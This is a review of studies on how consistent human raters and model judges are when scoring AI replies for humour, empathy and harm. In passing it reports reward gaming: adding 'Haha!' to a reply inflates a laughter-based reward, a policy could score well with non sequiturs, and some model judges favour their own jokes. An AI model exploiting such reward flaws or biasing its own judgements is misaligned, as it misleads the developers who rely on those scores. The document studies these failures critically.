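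Both figures include pairs in which the rater was not judging the same thing twice, so neither measures how often raters fail to repeat a judgement. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical replies. A rater who gives different scores to different replies may be responding to a real difference between them. The same problem probably explains why the inconsistency reported for PRISM is 55% in an appendix that uses a much larger pool of pairs. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests differed in ways that the researchers thought should affect the score. In one pair, for example, one request was for a scene of children tormenting a stray cat and the other was for a far more graphic version. On a stricter count that allowed for such differences, 78 of the 673 pairs of ratings (12%) were strongly inconsistent.

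One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Nearly a quarter of raters scored those two requests more than 30 points apart. Only 5% scored two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives that far apart, so raters' consistency depends heavily on the item.

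The researchers then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as inattention or confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled view. In the case closest to creative writing, the prompt asked for a small story about chicken and dumplings. The model offered advice on a cookbook instead, and the same person scored the reply once at 100 and once at 50. The researchers called this a constructed preference because a reader could see the reply either as anticipating a need or as ignoring the request.

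These labels depend largely on the content being rated. The researchers thought it implausible that anyone would have a stable preference about a greeting, so they classed every inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. They acknowledge that an answer with no preference behind it can look identical to one based on a very unstable constructed preference. The 57% share of non-attitudes is therefore better evidence of what kind of material people rated inconsistently than of what they were thinking.

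### Removing inconsistent raters

An obvious remedy is to drop the raters who contradict themselves. When Ghafouri and colleagues tried a version of this on PluriHarms, dropping the more inconsistent raters flipped the majority label (harmful or not harmful) for 18.6% of prompts. The basis of that percentage is unclear. In an appendix, they simulate panels of five raters and report that 17 prompts changed label when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but they don't explain how those counts relate to the 18.6%.

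Raters in the more consistent half also gave harm scores averaging 13.2 points higher than those in the less consistent half. The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this gap as the amount by which filtering shifts the mean rating. If the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half the gap, or 6.6 points.

The larger problem is that PluriHarms raters did not score the same requests twice. The filter instead takes the variation in each person's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divides it by the spread expected in a random selection of that person's scores. A rater who gives 95 to every request about cruelty to animals therefore looks very consistent. One who gives 40 to the mild scene with the cat and 95 to the graphic one looks less consistent, although she may have read both more carefully. Applied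 to jokes, the same filter would favour someone who finds every pun equally weak over someone who loves some and hates others.

The flipped labels therefore show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new labels are better. The link between consistency and strictness may partly result from the measure used. A developer who used this filter could also impose the stricter group's standards while believing she had removed noise. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves a reward model. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained little of the inconsistency, so developers can't simply use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

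Real repeats would make a better filter. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, which in their example adds only $250 to a $5,000 job. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is rather few for judging an individual. With 20 repeats, an observed rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so an ordinary rater and someone answering by coin flip could easily get the same score. Pooling the repeats across raters would give much stronger evidence about whether the task itself produces stable answers.

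### Swapped choices

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when their answers are changed. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. After some choices, a new page showed a single reply under a heading identifying it as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had picked it. On four trials per person, the page showed the reply they had rejected.

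Participants did not object to 182 (91%) of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of theirs. One person chose an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Each person chose before the swap, with both replies in view. The swap tested whether she remembered her choice and checked the next page against it. That is a separate ability from choosing consistently, so the experiment can't show that the original choices meant nothing. Someone could choose the same reply nine times out of ten and still fail to notice a switch, particularly on a page with one reply, no A or B label and a heading she had no reason to distrust. Some people may also have noticed and said nothing. When Wu asked afterwards, nine people who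 had objected to none of their swaps could describe the manipulation.

The explanations people wrote are more informative than the 91%. Language models sorted them, with some manual checking, by which reply they described.

| Explanation after a swap | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described the reply originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |
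| Objected to the swap | 18 | 9.0% |

In about a third of cases, people who had apparently missed the swap still gave reasons that fitted their real choice, which is some evidence that they had reasons for those choices. The 21% who defended the reply they had not chosen are more worrying for developers who collect written explanations, because a fluent explanation doesn't prove that the writer chose for that reason. This may help to explain why Prolific's model judge predicted votes barely any better when it had the rater's own past reasoning.

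Wu leaves the repeatability of preferences to future work. A natural next step is to show people the same pairs a week later. If they returned to their original choices, the swap would have shown little more than poor monitoring. But if they still preferred the reply they had been tricked into defending, asking for an explanation could itself change what raters prefer. Wu cites earlier research in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices. Wu also ran related tests on model judges and reward models with corrupted labels, but those concern different parts of the pipeline.

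### A preference that wins 75% of the time

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that inconsistent judgements can reflect a real but weak preference. On this view, a model can reasonably learn the preference of someone who picks reply A over reply B in 75% of contexts.

For many ordinary preferences, a low repeat rate is not in itself a reason to throw data away. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time would repeat her choice only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), less often than the ten people in the three-day test. Yet with enough clicks on similar pairs, the Bradley-Terry model can easily fit her choices by giving A a score about 1.1 higher than B.

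The argument depends on why she picks B the other 25% of the time. Suppose she always clicks the reply on the left, and A is on the left in three comparisons out of four. She will pick A 75% of the time even though she has no preference between the replies. Randomising the positions would bring A down to 50%, but it would not correct for a habit of choosing replies that apologise, because the apology stays in the same reply whichever side it is on.

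The 75% can also come from differing circumstances. A rater may prefer comfort when she has just read a sad conversation and practical advice when she hasn't. Both preferences are real, but the average depends on how often each situation arose during her shift, and the chatbot's users may face a different mix. If she has taken "empathetic" to mean "polite", her 75% is a good estimate of a preference about politeness, not empathy.

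### Hearing the joke again

Repeated film ratings collected by Hill, Stead and colleagues showed that taste can be stable. But people have often settled on an opinion of a film long before they rate it, whereas a rater usually reads a chatbot's joke for the first time when asked to rate it.

The same text can also affect a rater differently on a second reading. A joke depends partly on surprise, so a lower score the next week may accurately reflect that it is now less funny to her. Asking which of two jokes is funnier reduces this problem somewhat, because both have lost their surprise, although a joke with a twist probably loses more than one with a good turn of phrase. A persuasive argument may have changed the rater's mind the first time, so she rereads it with a different opinion. A rater who has had a bad week since first reading a comforting message may have a better idea of what helps.

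A repeat test for these qualities could include a second group who first see the material on the later date. If the newcomers split between two jokes as the first group originally did, but the returning raters have moved towards one of them, repetition is the likely cause. If the returning raters split as before but many individuals have swapped sides, their choices are simply unstable, and the repeat rate can set a ceiling.

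## Humour: how far raters, crowds and models agree

One of the largest collections of judgements about humour comes from *The New Yorker*'s weekly contest, in which readers supply a caption for a cartoon. According to *Humor in Collective Discourse* (Radev, Stent and colleagues, 2015), more than 5,000 readers enter, the editors pick three captions, and readers vote for the funniest. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) used the contest to test whether AI models could match captions to cartoons, tell finalists from other entries, and explain the jokes. In the matching test, people picked the right caption out of five 94% of the time, while the best model working from the image did so 62% of the time.

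Choosing three finalists leaves thousands of captions unranked. In later contests, visitors to a voting page also rated captions as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and their votes produced a ranking of all the captions. An algorithm chose which captions to show, favouring the promising ones. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a caption could have from a few dozen to a few thousand ratings, so positions far down the list are less certain than those at the top.

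### Predicting the crowd

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could learn the crowd's ranking. They trained it on 279 caption contests and tested it on another 100. Easy pairs matched a caption ranked 1–10 with one ranked 1000–1009, and closer pairs matched one ranked 30–39 with one ranked 300–309. With more than 6,000 entries a week, even a caption ranked 1000 placed above about five-sixths of the entries.

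| Judge | Easy pairs | Closer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations of the jokes | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

Fine-tuning, or further training, on 5,580 pairs labelled with the crowd's favourite gave the largest improvement. GPT-4o had worked from written descriptions of the cartoons, 23.5% of which contained errors, such as mistaking two snakes for a turtle and a snake. Correcting these errors raised the prompted model's accuracy from 70% to 73%, and explanations by a stronger model, o1-preview, raised it to 76%. A humour expert thought that more than 85% of those explanations captured the joke, so a model could explain why a caption was funny and still fail to predict whether people would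 prefer it.

The researchers also told models whose taste to imitate. They wrote nine personas, including a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up with the magazine and Bob Mankoff, the cartoon editor who created the contest. The lawyer persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 easy pairs, a gain of six pairs that could easily be luck. The Mankoff persona made no difference, and another model, o3-mini, did worse with every persona than with none.

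These figures also make the size of the benefit from fine-tuning uncertain. The 67.3% in the table already includes the best persona, worked examples and explanations, yet much the same set-up scored 76.5% on the smaller set. Fine-tuning therefore added about fifteen points by the first comparison and perhaps six by the second. It probably helped, since even the lower estimate is positive, but "from 67% to 82%" may overstate the gain.

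The closer pairs are the more relevant test for training, because a policy's jokes for one prompt are likely to resemble each other more than a winning caption resembles the one ranked thousandth. The best fine-tuned model was wrong on more than a third of these closer pairs. Some of those errors may be due to faults in the ranking, because middle-ranked captions had fewer votes.

### Experts with their own taste

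The model that the paper describes as matching human experts had a different task from theirs. The five experts, a group of cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts that included Mankoff, chose the caption they found funnier. They were not asked to predict the crowd's preference, whereas the model had trained on thousands of the crowd's choices. The 78% therefore measures how far the experts shared the crowd's taste, and an expert who "missed" a pair may have disagreed with the crowd rather than misjudged its preference.

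The experts also disagreed with each other. Two of them typically chose the same caption in 77% of easy pairs and 68% of closer ones. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two raters, was 0.36 and 0.23 respectively. Zhou and colleagues call this strong agreement in the main text but, more accurately, "fair to moderate" in an appendix.

Ordinary people may match the crowd even less often. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) gave the same kinds of pairs to 21 people without special expertise, who chose the crowd's favourite in 54.7% of easy pairs and 52.3% of closer ones. A professional captionist scored 60% and 40%. The researchers attribute the captionist's low scores to a known split between editors, who value originality and craft, and the public, who prefer more accessible jokes. That may be true, but each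 task had only 15 questions, so the captionist got nine right on the easy pairs and six on the closer ones. Fifteen questions also provide weak evidence about the other 21 people, however many answers they gave.

Training on the crowd's choices does not reliably produce 82% accuracy. Vural and colleagues trained a model partly by rewarding it for choosing the crowd's favourite, and it scored 62.6% on easy pairs and 50.9% on closer ones, far below the fine-tuned GPT-4o. Their model started from a different base model and had to interpret the drawings itself, without corrected descriptions, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

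### When both jokes are funny

Comparing two jokes is harder when both are funny. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had nine language models write jokes for the same prompts, which were mostly news headlines in one test and a wider mix in the other. Model judges then picked the funnier joke in each pair. To check the judges, three master's students with some background in humour research rated 90 pairs, chosen so that both jokes were funny, without knowing which models had written the jokes.

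| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Three people | 0.416 |
| Two people at a time | 0.334 to 0.446 |
| One person and the Llama 3.3 judge | 0.434 to 0.458 |
| Three people and the Llama 3.3 judge | 0.432 |
| Three people and the Qwen 2.5 judge | 0.407 |
| The two model judges | 0.505 |

On the usual reading, people agreed moderately, models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and the two models agreed slightly more. But the researchers recorded each vote as the name of the winning model, and that inflates alpha. If the whole pool of votes contains nine names in equal numbers, two votes drawn at random differ 8/9 of the time, and that is the chance disagreement alpha corrects for. Raters who flipped coins would disagree on half the pairs, and their alpha would be

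1 − 0.5 / 0.889 = 0.44

If the researchers had recorded each vote as "left" or "right", the same coin flips would have given an alpha of about zero. Some models won more often than others, which lowers the coin-flip figure somewhat, so the students may well have agreed more often than chance, but the 0.416 alone is not enough to establish that. Ajayi and Mitra also report that human–human and human–Llama agreement did not differ significantly for two of the students, which is also what we would expect if all of them were guessing.

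In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) asked three people to judge 60 pairs of jokes. All three chose the same joke in 19 pairs (31.7%). Three people choosing at random would all agree on 15 pairs (25%) on average, and a difference of four is well within chance.

All three raters chose the same joke in 31.7% of pairs and split two to one in the rest, so any two raters agreed about 54% of the time on average. At that rate of agreement, a predictor that doesn't know who is voting could match at most about 65% of individual votes. The model judge matched 52.4%. It matched the majority on 58.3% of pairs, which the paper calls well above chance, although 35 out of 60 is a fairly ordinary result for guessing. The paper also reports an alpha of 0.412, counting the judge as a rater, which is hard to reconcile with 54% agreement unless the votes were again coded by model name.

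### Nine models in nearly the same order

The rankings of whole models were much steadier. The Llama and Qwen judges each decided 25,200 contests between jokes and agreed on 82.9% of them. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by counting the pairs they order the same way and the pairs they order oppositely, was 0.889 on both sets of prompts. This means the judges agreed on the order of 34 of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models. On the headline prompts, the Llama judge put Gemini 2.5 Pro third and the Qwen judge put it fifth, but both put GPT-5 first and the smallest Qwen model last.

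Averages over hundreds of prompts will be steadier than single judgements, and some of these models had very different win rates. With Llama as the judge, GPT-5 won 84% of its contests on headlines, while the smallest Qwen model won 6.5%.

The two judges also used the same prompt, which told them to look for things like incongruity, timing and a well-placed punchline, so they could make the same mistakes about what is funny. The way they were selected may also have made them agree more than two judges picked at random would. In *HumorGen*, which used the same two judges, Ajayi and Mitra rejected Gemini 2.5 Pro and another candidate partly because those models' verdicts were less consistent with the chosen pair's. Nobody asked people to rank the nine models.

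### How judges fail by default

Ajayi and Mitra arrived at these two judges after many attempts. They report that no model they tried judged humour reliably by default, and they document the failures in unusual detail.

Numerical scores performed worst. When the Llama judge rated jokes from 0 to 100, its scores fell in a narrow band near the top. Fifteen jokes about experts "weighing in" on body wipes received only six different scores, with rambling jokes of more than 150 words among the highest and shorter puns on weight among the lowest. The researchers then tried to get finer distinctions by splitting the score into four parts, such as incongruity and punchline, but 88.5% of jokes scored exactly 70.0, and on almost a third of headlines every joke tied. On a scale from 1 to 20, 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16.

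Scores like these can harm training, because a formula like DeepSeek's turns even tiny differences into full-sized updates. But if every joke in a group gets 70, the policy learns nothing from that group.

Direct comparison solved the crowding, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, each preferred their own jokes in 87.5% of contests and ranked themselves first. For GPT-5 this is weak evidence of bias, because the Llama judge also gave it a win rate of 84%. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, which won only 62.6% of its headline contests under the Llama judge. This pilot used just five headlines, so the rates are rough. Another early version asked the judge to reason at length before choosing, and the judge declared about 62% of pairs a tie. Ties became less common once the researchers told it to trust its first impression.

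### Funny answers to the wrong question

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found an error that more votes would not average out. The study used *oogiri*, a form of Japanese comedy in which a performer receives a topic and has to give a funny answer. The researchers collected answers to 200 topics from two competition websites, and four people and three language models rated each answer from 0 to 4. As a control, the researchers attached some popular answers to unrelated topics.

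| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes on the website | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Average number of votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Taken from another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People found the misplaced answers, which had no connection to the topic, much less funny than even the least popular real ones, but Gemini rated them almost as highly as the winners. Across all the answers, the correlation between people's and models' funniness ratings was only 0.17 to 0.27. Random differences between the human raters would lower that correlation, but they can't explain why all three models rated the misplaced answers so highly.

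Sakabe and colleagues suspect that training has made the models rate answers too highly, since even the least popular answers got good marks. They found that people's funniness ratings correlated most strongly with empathy, meaning how relatable an answer was, while the models' ratings correlated most strongly with novelty. The correlation with novelty fits the results for misplaced answers, because an answer to another topic is unexpected. If a developer used one of these models as the reward, a policy could raise its score with non sequiturs. The models did, however, rate deliberately serious answers as unfunny.

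These off-the-shelf models had not been trained on the websites' votes. The kind of fine-tuning that worked for captions might close some of the gap, at least for these websites' audiences.

### Training the joke writer

Predicting votes is easier than writing something people will vote for. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released the caption contest's votes in *Humor in AI* and reported limited success in using such preferences to train models to write captions. They tried RLHF and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Their results come from older models, but later work has not clearly overturned them.

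Researchers have since tended to use votes to train evaluators. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) trained a version of Llama 3 to match human caption rankings and used a separate system to write new captions. Twelve people gave those captions average scores of 3.51 and 3.38 out of 5 on two datasets, compared with 3.11 and 2.47 for the next best method. Raters were instructed to give any irrelevant caption a 1, so some of the advantage may have come from relevance rather than humour.

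*HumorGen* tested preference training more directly, although its preferences came from a model judge. For each of 1,200 prompts, two large models wrote 24 jokes in the style of characters such as a cynic and an absurdist, and the Llama judge ranked them. A much smaller model then learned to imitate the top ten for each prompt, after which it beat several far larger models. Ajayi and Mitra next trained it with DPO on 6,000 pairs of high- and low-ranked jokes, which made no clear difference. The Llama judge's rating fell from 1,128 to 1,124, while the Qwen judge slightly preferred the new version. A third method, which weighted all 24 jokes by their ranking, made the model worse.

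The researchers conclude that the model had already learned from good examples what the preferences could have taught it. The judge may instead have been able to tell good jokes from bad ones but not good from better, in which case more of its preferences would mostly add noise. Either way, the same Llama judge chose the training examples and scored the results, so a model that learned the judge's preferences would score well. In the paper's most striking failure, training on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian cut the model's rating from 1,084 to 653, but an audience might not have rated the results as poorly as the judge did.

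Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, rewarded humour without using votes. The model being trained chatted with a partner about office tasks, and a third model continued the conversation as a listener. The trained model's reward rose with the probability that the listener would laugh, and it earned further credit for staying on topic and not repeating itself. Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the predicted probability of laughter several hundredfold on average, so the scoring had to ignore laughter from both speakers. With that fix, the overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, partly because fewer conversations failed outright. The humour component gained 0.0092, short of Larson's preset target of 0.015. No people rated the jokes, so this gain is only in predicted laughter.

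### Whose taste a model learns

The caption results suggest that a model can learn a crowd's taste. Zhou and colleagues tested their model on cartoons it had not seen, so it can't have memorised the answers. Using personas to describe the audience did not work as well as using the audience's votes.

However, the model learned a ranking of averages, which can be exact and still wrong about many individuals, as with the raters who split between comfort and practical advice. Suppose 40% of voters find one caption funny, 30% find another funny, and the two judgements are independent. Then 28% like only the first and 18% like only the second. A model that always picks the first matches the crowd's ranking perfectly but is wrong about 39% of the voters who have a preference.

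The small studies suggest that humour often works this way. Raters in *HumorGen* barely agreed with each other, and people without special expertise seldom did much better than chance at choosing the crowd's favourite captions. A model with 82% accuracy on the crowd's ranking would therefore probably do considerably worse on one voter's choices. Nobody has reported a model's accuracy on individual voters, though, and the studies are too small to estimate it. If the contest's organisers can link each visitor's votes, they could hold some visitors out of the training data and count how often the model predicts each one's choices.

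For a developer, the distinction matters most when the audience changes. Votes in a *New Yorker* contest reflect the voters' taste, which is a systematic error for anyone who doesn't share it. A chatbot trained on those votes would tell everyone the kind of joke those voters like.

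## Empathy: what experts, lay raters and models can judge

A rater who calls a reply empathetic could mean that it does something visible, such as naming the other person's feelings or asking a question before giving advice. She could instead mean that the recipient will feel understood, or that the reply will benefit him.

For the man who lost his job, any careful reader can check whether a reply contains the recommended phrases. Only he can report whether it comforts him, and its effect on what he does next may not become clear for weeks. A reply can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Reply A could contain all the recommended phrases and still strike him as a form letter, while a reply that he finds very comforting could encourage him to put off telling his wife. Researchers have reported agreement on empathy and supportiveness ranging from close to zero to about 0.8,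 and the range is partly due to asking raters for different things.

### Acts that leave a trace in the text

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) mostly measures agreement about visible acts. The researchers took 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support, 50 from each of four datasets. Each dataset had its own framework, a set of questions about the replies, for a total of 21 questions. Three experts in communication answered every question. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts two ratings close together on a scale as a smaller disagreement than two far apart.

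| What the question asks about | Experts with each other (median pair) | Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
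| "Interpretations" (communicating an understanding of feelings) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The experts agreed well about advice and questions, which anyone can point to in the text, but much less about whether a reply communicated an understanding of the person's feelings. On that judgement, two experts agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. The third had probably read the question differently, and a clearer definition might have helped.

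Kumar and colleagues argue that agreement suffers when a framework treats empathy as a single quality, but their evidence is thin. The framework they criticise had the lowest average agreement, yet agreement on its one empathy question was 0.53, close to the median for all 21 questions. The average was low mainly because agreement on a fluency question was only 0.28, perhaps because nearly all the replies were easy to read, which left the experts few differences to agree on. Breaking empathy into parts didn't always produce distinct judgements either. In another framework, the experts answered so similarly on whether a reply would make someone feel "understood", "validated" or "accepted" that the questions were largely redundant.

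### A model that had read the instructions

The comparison between Gemini's 0.60 and the experts' 0.58 gives Gemini an advantage. The researchers compared each expert with one other expert, but compared Gemini with the median of all three, which contains less random error. If a single expert's reliability is 0.58, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.81 for the average of three experts. A fourth expert as good as the others should then score about √(0.58 × 0.81) = 0.68 against that average. Gemini was therefore close to the experts but probably slightly worse.

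The model also had more help than the crowdworkers. Its prompt included a theory of empathic communication, worked examples and three conversations that experts had already scored. In one example, a 52-year-old has just lost his job, and the supporter tells him that he is still young and asks whether he has looked into unemployment benefits. According to the prompt, this reply rushes past his fear, and supporters should acknowledge feelings before offering solutions. A model with those instructions would probably mark down reply B for mentioning severance terms so early. Some of its agreement with the experts therefore shows that it can follow their standard, which is useful if developers want that standard, but isn't evidence that it has better judgement than the crowd.

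The crowdworkers did make some striking errors by the experts' standard. They gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When the experts judged a reply in one dataset dismissive, at least one crowdworker had marked it as validating or understanding 48% of the time. Four crowdworkers put one supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", in four different categories. No pair of experts disagreed in this way, but some conversations had up to eleven crowdworkers and so more chances for a stray answer.

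Gemini was no better in practice than the crowd at spotting dismissal, with a kappa of 0.17. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14 or less on this. These low scores matter more for training than the good median does, because a judge won't penalise a policy for dismissal it doesn't detect.

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four model judges with three experts who had psychiatric training, using 1,000 conversations with ten replies each. The judges scored empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts on a five-point scale. If they had added the same amount to every reply's score, the excess would cancel out in DeepSeek's formula. But their average empathy scores were between 4.6 and 4.8, which leaves little room to distinguish a good reply from a better one. The judges ranked nine models for empathy in roughly the same order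 as the experts, but only on scores averaged over 1,000 conversations.

### Asking the person who received the reply

In one of Kumar and colleagues' datasets, the people who had described their problems rated how understood, validated and cared for the replies made them feel. Their ratings agreed with the crowdworkers' at a median kappa of 0.33 and with the experts' at only 0.11.

These results could mean that training in communication makes someone a worse judge of how a recipient feels, but the researchers suggest that recipients and crowdworkers agreed because both rated generously. Weighted kappa penalises differences in level, so two lenient groups can match each other better than either matches a strict one, even if all three would rank the replies in the same order. Comparing only the rankings would show whether the crowdworkers had any insight into how recipients felt.

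*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) used lay annotators because patients' ratings of a clinician's empathy often differ from clinicians' own. This is a reasonable choice if the aim is to predict how patients will feel, but a healthy annotator with no medical training still has to imagine being the patient.

In a pilot for *EMPA* (2026), a benchmark for empathetic dialogue, annotators found it difficult to react as an assigned character, such as an elite climber or someone with a rare disease. They tended to fall back on stereotypes, and their standards drifted with their mood. The researchers decided not to treat the ratings as correct answers for fine distinctions, and noted that the same reply can comfort one person and patronise another.

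Lay raters do better when they only have to rank replies. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026), people's scores for the same text varied widely, but they generally ranked an empathetic reply above a neutral or unempathetic one. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, likewise found that participants reliably recognised that replies following expert norms expressed more empathy. At least in the first study, the researchers had built differences in empathy into the replies, so these were probably easier to compare than two drafts from a well-trained chatbot, which would differ less.

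### Three psychiatrists

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked experts to judge that kind of polished reply. Four language models each answered 90 invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. Three psychiatrists rated the 360 replies on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session discussing the rubric and practising on examples.

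The ICC for a single rater ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. By the usual conventions, anything below 0.40 is poor.

| Scale (5 is best) | Psychiatrist A, mean | Psychiatrist B, mean | Psychiatrist C, mean | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
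| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their scores for replies about suicide were on average 0.598 points from the panel's mean, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Scores for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations were slightly further from the mean, at 0.602. The gap between topics is small on a five-point scale, but seven of the ten replies with the largest disagreements were about suicide or self-harm, which made up only a fifth of the set.

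In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A first asked of every reply, "could this hurt someone?", and generally passed those that could not. B worried about safe replies that were "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". C emphasised culture and the user's circumstances, which a chatbot can't see.

The clearest disagreement was over boundaries, meaning how well a reply conveys the limits of an AI. C gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, so C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. A was satisfied if a reply didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

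### Why the two panels differ

Agreement was 0.53 on the single empathy question in Kumar and colleagues' study, but only 0.20 on Jafari and colleagues' empathy scale. Weighted kappa and this form of ICC are similar enough for a rough comparison, so the gap needs explaining.

Part of the difference in agreement between the two studies probably comes from the replies. Kumar and colleagues used replies written by people, including Reddit users and paid volunteers, some of whom were curt or talked about themselves. Jafari and colleagues used replies from four capable chatbots, which are rarely curt and rarely talk about themselves. With the same raters, roughly halving the spread in reply quality would be enough to cut agreement from 0.53 to 0.20.

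The two studies also used different kinds of raters. Kumar and colleagues' experts were three of the paper's own authors, one of whom had trained with another. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties, outlooks and patients. Kumar and colleagues' experts were therefore more likely to share a standard before they began rating.

The questions also differed in form. Many of Kumar and colleagues' questions concern one act, such as giving unsolicited advice. Jafari and colleagues' empathy scale combines warmth, compassion, normalising feelings, open-mindedness and freedom from stigma in a single score, so each psychiatrist had to decide how much weight to give each quality. The stakes may also have mattered. A clumsy reply to a complaint about work is unlikely to do much harm, but a psychiatrist who reads a clumsy reply to a suicidal person has to imagine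 what happens next, and two psychiatrists may imagine different patients.

These differences all affect the results in the same direction, and two studies aren't enough to tell how much each contributes. An informative experiment would be to have Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists answer Kumar and colleagues' questions about the same 360 replies.

### Is the disagreement signal?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging the scores erases them. If so, collecting more ratings won't resolve the disagreement, and a developer who trains a counsellor model on psychologists' preferences is choosing a school of thought, perhaps unintentionally.

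The ratings aren't random, and most of the disagreement on the boundaries scale comes from some psychiatrists being consistently stricter than others. Scores on that scale differed from the panel's mean for the same reply by about 0.77 points on average. If each psychiatrist had given every reply his or her own average score, the difference would still have been 0.69.

Psychiatrists can differ systematically in strictness without differing in philosophy, and a difference in strictness is little evidence of which replies they would prefer. Raters can also have a negative Krippendorff's alpha without ranking replies in opposite orders. If three raters gave every reply 4, 4 and 2 respectively, their alpha would be −0.5, though none of them ranked any reply above another. The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries therefore doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' claim that when one psychiatrist scored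 high, the others scored low. The researchers also note that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but C gave a 2 to 92% of all replies.

A reward model would learn from raters' choices between two replies, and a rater's strictness doesn't affect those choices. The ICCs therefore can't show how often A, B and C would have chosen differently. C's row of 2s suggests that C would often have had no preference on boundaries.

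The rubric for the harm scales defines 5 as no foreseeable harm, so C's high scores should mean that C saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues interpret them the opposite way and describe C as finding the replies both more harmful and less adequate. If C followed the rubric, they are wrong about harm, and C did not have the uniformly negative view they describe. If C reversed the scale, some of the disagreement would come from C misreading the rubric, but C would also have judged the average reply to be almost as harmful as possible, which is hard to believe.

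The three raters also each represent a different outlook, so the effect of an outlook can't be separated from the quirks of the one psychiatrist who holds it. Anything peculiar to C, for example, looks like a feature of culturally informed psychiatry. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows whether they would repeat their scores. The reasons they gave in interviews after the ratings may not be what led to their scores. Wu's swapped choices showed that people can fluently defend a choice they didn't make.

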